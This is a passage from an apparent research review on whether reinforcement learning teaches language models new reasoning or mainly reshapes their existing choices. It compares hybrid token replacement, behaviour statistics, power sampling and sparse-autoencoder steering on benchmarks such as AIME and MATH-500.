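| Condition | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token where the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
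| Hybrid | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Force "Wait" where a new heading would follow a formula | 4.5 | 20.8 |

One opening word recovered 35% of the gain. Part of that recovery may come from formatting, because the base model often began by continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem. But missing answers explain little of the full training gain. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses had no final answer, and if those had been right as often as the others, its pass@1 would have risen only to about 11.4%.

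The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own most probable token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choice of tokens rather than from less random sampling.

Inserting "Wait" by rule made the model worse. Another version inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses the word about as often, but at more useful points. The base model's uncertainty shows where a decision is needed but not what to write there, which is the main difficulty. A classifier that used only the base model's confidence and the position in the text was very good at identifying where training had changed the probabilities most.

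### Which habits go with right answers

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied such habits in 15,282 answers from 15 models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each answer. For each behaviour b, they calculated

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The results in the table are for text-only models, except the frequencies, which also include models that read images. The last column compares eight answers that Qwen3-4B gave to the same question in thinking mode, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison.

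| Behaviour | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in standard models | Lift, points | Lift on the same question, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning | About equal | About equal | +79.6 | +30.5 |

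Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours reasoning training makes more common are not those most associated with success. The result for confidence is partly circular, though, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged whether the model's confidence was justified. Answers labelled as showing justified confidence were right 99.6% of the time.

Self-correction looks more useful when answers to the same question are compared. Among answers with at least one detected error, those with self-correction were also 39 points more likely to end up right. This fits the failure of the "Wait" rules, since a correction helps only if there is an error to correct. On LogiQA2, a logic test that rewards quickly recognising the form of an argument, standard models scored higher than reasoning models (58.4% to 54.1%).

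These are correlations, and reinforcement learning is not the only source of the habits. In OLMo 3 models that had only been fine-tuned on examples, self-correction appeared in 34.5% of the reasoning version's answers and 1.0% of the standard version's.

### Power sampling

If training only makes a base model's likeliest answers more common, a different way of sampling might achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole answers from the power distribution

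p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability of writing answer x, and the sum runs over all possible answers. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature, the usual way to favour likely text, applies the power to each token separately, so the results can differ from those of the power distribution, which applies it to whole answers. Suppose a model can begin with A, which leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. At the corresponding low temperature, the model begins with B 84% of the time, because B is the likelier first token. Under the power distribution, it begins with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the likeliest complete answer.

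Calculating the sum over all answers is impossible in practice, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)^α q(old)] / [p(old)^α q(new)]), where q is the probability of proposing that version from the other. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
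4. After ten rewriting attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this came close to GRPO on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and scored higher on HumanEval.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

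Low temperature alone produced over three-quarters of the improvement on MATH-500, while power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Some of the MATH-500 gain may also come from better recall, since many of the problems were evidently in this model's training data.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits from power sampling, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which partly explains the smaller improvement. Power sampling also did not help the model solve a wider range of problems. Given eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, the model solved 400 at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

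On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable token scored 13.3% with far less computation. Qwen3-8B-Base scored lower with power sampling on both exams.

The benchmark results probably differ because the base model's most likely answers are often right on MATH-500 and usually wrong on AIME. Favouring likely text therefore helps on MATH-500 but can reinforce mistakes on AIME. The sampler also worked less well on long answers. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

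These failures don't show how well the power distribution itself works, because practical samplers may not sample from it accurately. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers mostly search for high-probability text. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a simpler method that repeatedly kept the most probable partial answers scored 70.0%, while a newer power sampler scored 70.6%. Training the base model to match the power distribution more closely made its answers uselessly short, because every added token lowers an answer's total probability. The same training helped the instruct version, which had already learned how long an answer should be.

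Better samplers may do somewhat more. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, restart the rewriting where the model is most uncertain, and report better results than when they restart at random positions. Zhang and colleagues tried a related idea on AIME. They rewrote only where they predicted training would have changed the model most, and pass@1 stayed at 9.8%.

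### Accuracy without the loss of variety

The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared by 256 attempts, similar to earlier studies in which the pass@k curves crossed. The hybrid kept most of the accuracy and did better with many attempts. The table comes from a separate, larger run on the same AIME problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
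| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its similar lead over the base model is less certain, because the confidence interval for that lead includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each complete answer, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, gave a pass@256 of only 61.5%. The advantage therefore comes from combining the models within an answer.

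One reason may be that the hybrid's answers vary more than the trained model's. In 16 attempts at a problem, the trained model produced 3.2 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the base model 15.6. More varied answers also bring more lucky guesses, which counted as correct because Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token, so it might not win at equal compute. Still, the result suggests that much of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning does not depend on losing variety.

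### Changes inside the model

Researchers have also changed a model's internal activity instead of its text. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent this activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. Some features correspond to recognisable behaviours, such as checking a result.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used sparse autoencoders to sort sentences written by reasoning models into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes that kind of step more likely. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever its most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, they used the reasoning model's activity to choose which kind of step to encourage. The table shows four of the nine pairs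 they tested. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of Qwen models trained only by reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Base model, MATH-500 | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

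Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gain for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the five trained on example solutions (distillation). Steering toward a random kind of step recovered much less than steering toward the right one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones.

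The smallest models and GSM8K raised the 76% average considerably. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, steering recovered only 49% to 60% on the two harder tests. The reasoning model also guided the base model throughout, so deciding "when" involves a great deal of skill. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could reflect a weakness of the method. However, *Sparse but Critical* supports their distinction with a different measurement, since fine-tuning on examples changed the probabilities at far more positions than reinforcement learning did.

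This difference matters for small reasoning models because most of the highest-scoring ones were distilled. Steering recovered almost nothing for the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, but 12% to 32% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones, depending on the test. Larger base models may therefore already be able to perform more of the steps that a teacher model demonstrates.

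In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that brief training can teach a model mainly formatting. They used one sparse autoencoder to compare Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before, during and after 600 steps of GRPO. The features that grew stronger mostly marked line breaks, formulas and the boundaries between steps. Artificially strengthening these features in the original model had nearly the same effect as training.

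| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 |
| Before training, with features strengthened | 19.2 | 33.3 |
| After training | 17.5 | 30.8 |

The differences in the last column are within the noise. In a longer run, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so training eventually improved the answers as well as their presentation. Some of what a model needs for arithmetic is also hard to produce by activating features directly. Suppressing a set of arithmetic features in the trained model lowered its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the original model recovered only about six points of the 34-point gain from training.

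Du and colleagues then looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed when always choosing its most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 random attempts at each, so training had not made these problems solvable for the first time. This is a weak test of whether training can ever do so, because the original model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts on average.

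### Better selection or new decisions

These experiments may show that reinforcement learning improves how a model selects among steps it can already take. The base model writes 96% of the hybrid's text, including most of the check in the worked example. *Sparse but Critical* also found that training mainly shifts probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The experiments may instead show that training adds decisions the base model would not make. Using the base model's own preferred tokens recovers little of the later gain on AIME, and power sampling does not find the better tokens.

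The two readings are compatible because combining known skills can look like a new ability. A base model almost never completes a solution that needs many unlikely choices in a row, but training that makes each choice likely can make the whole solution common without teaching any new kind of step. On AIME, the base model matches the trained one when each gets 256 attempts per problem, so most of the problems the trained model solves probably need only a few unlikely choices.

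The gains in these experiments are also modest. Zhang and colleagues' trained model scored 22.9% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's distilled Qwen3-4B scores 65.6% in thinking mode, with a much higher output limit. Replacing 4% of the tokens may not be enough to recover that larger gain, especially if distillation teaches new steps. The intervention experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and tested them almost entirely on mathematics. Many of the training runs were short, and most answers had to fit within a few thousand tokens. All the interventions pair a model with its own trained version, so they do not test whether a small reasoning model's choices would help a larger standard model in the same way.
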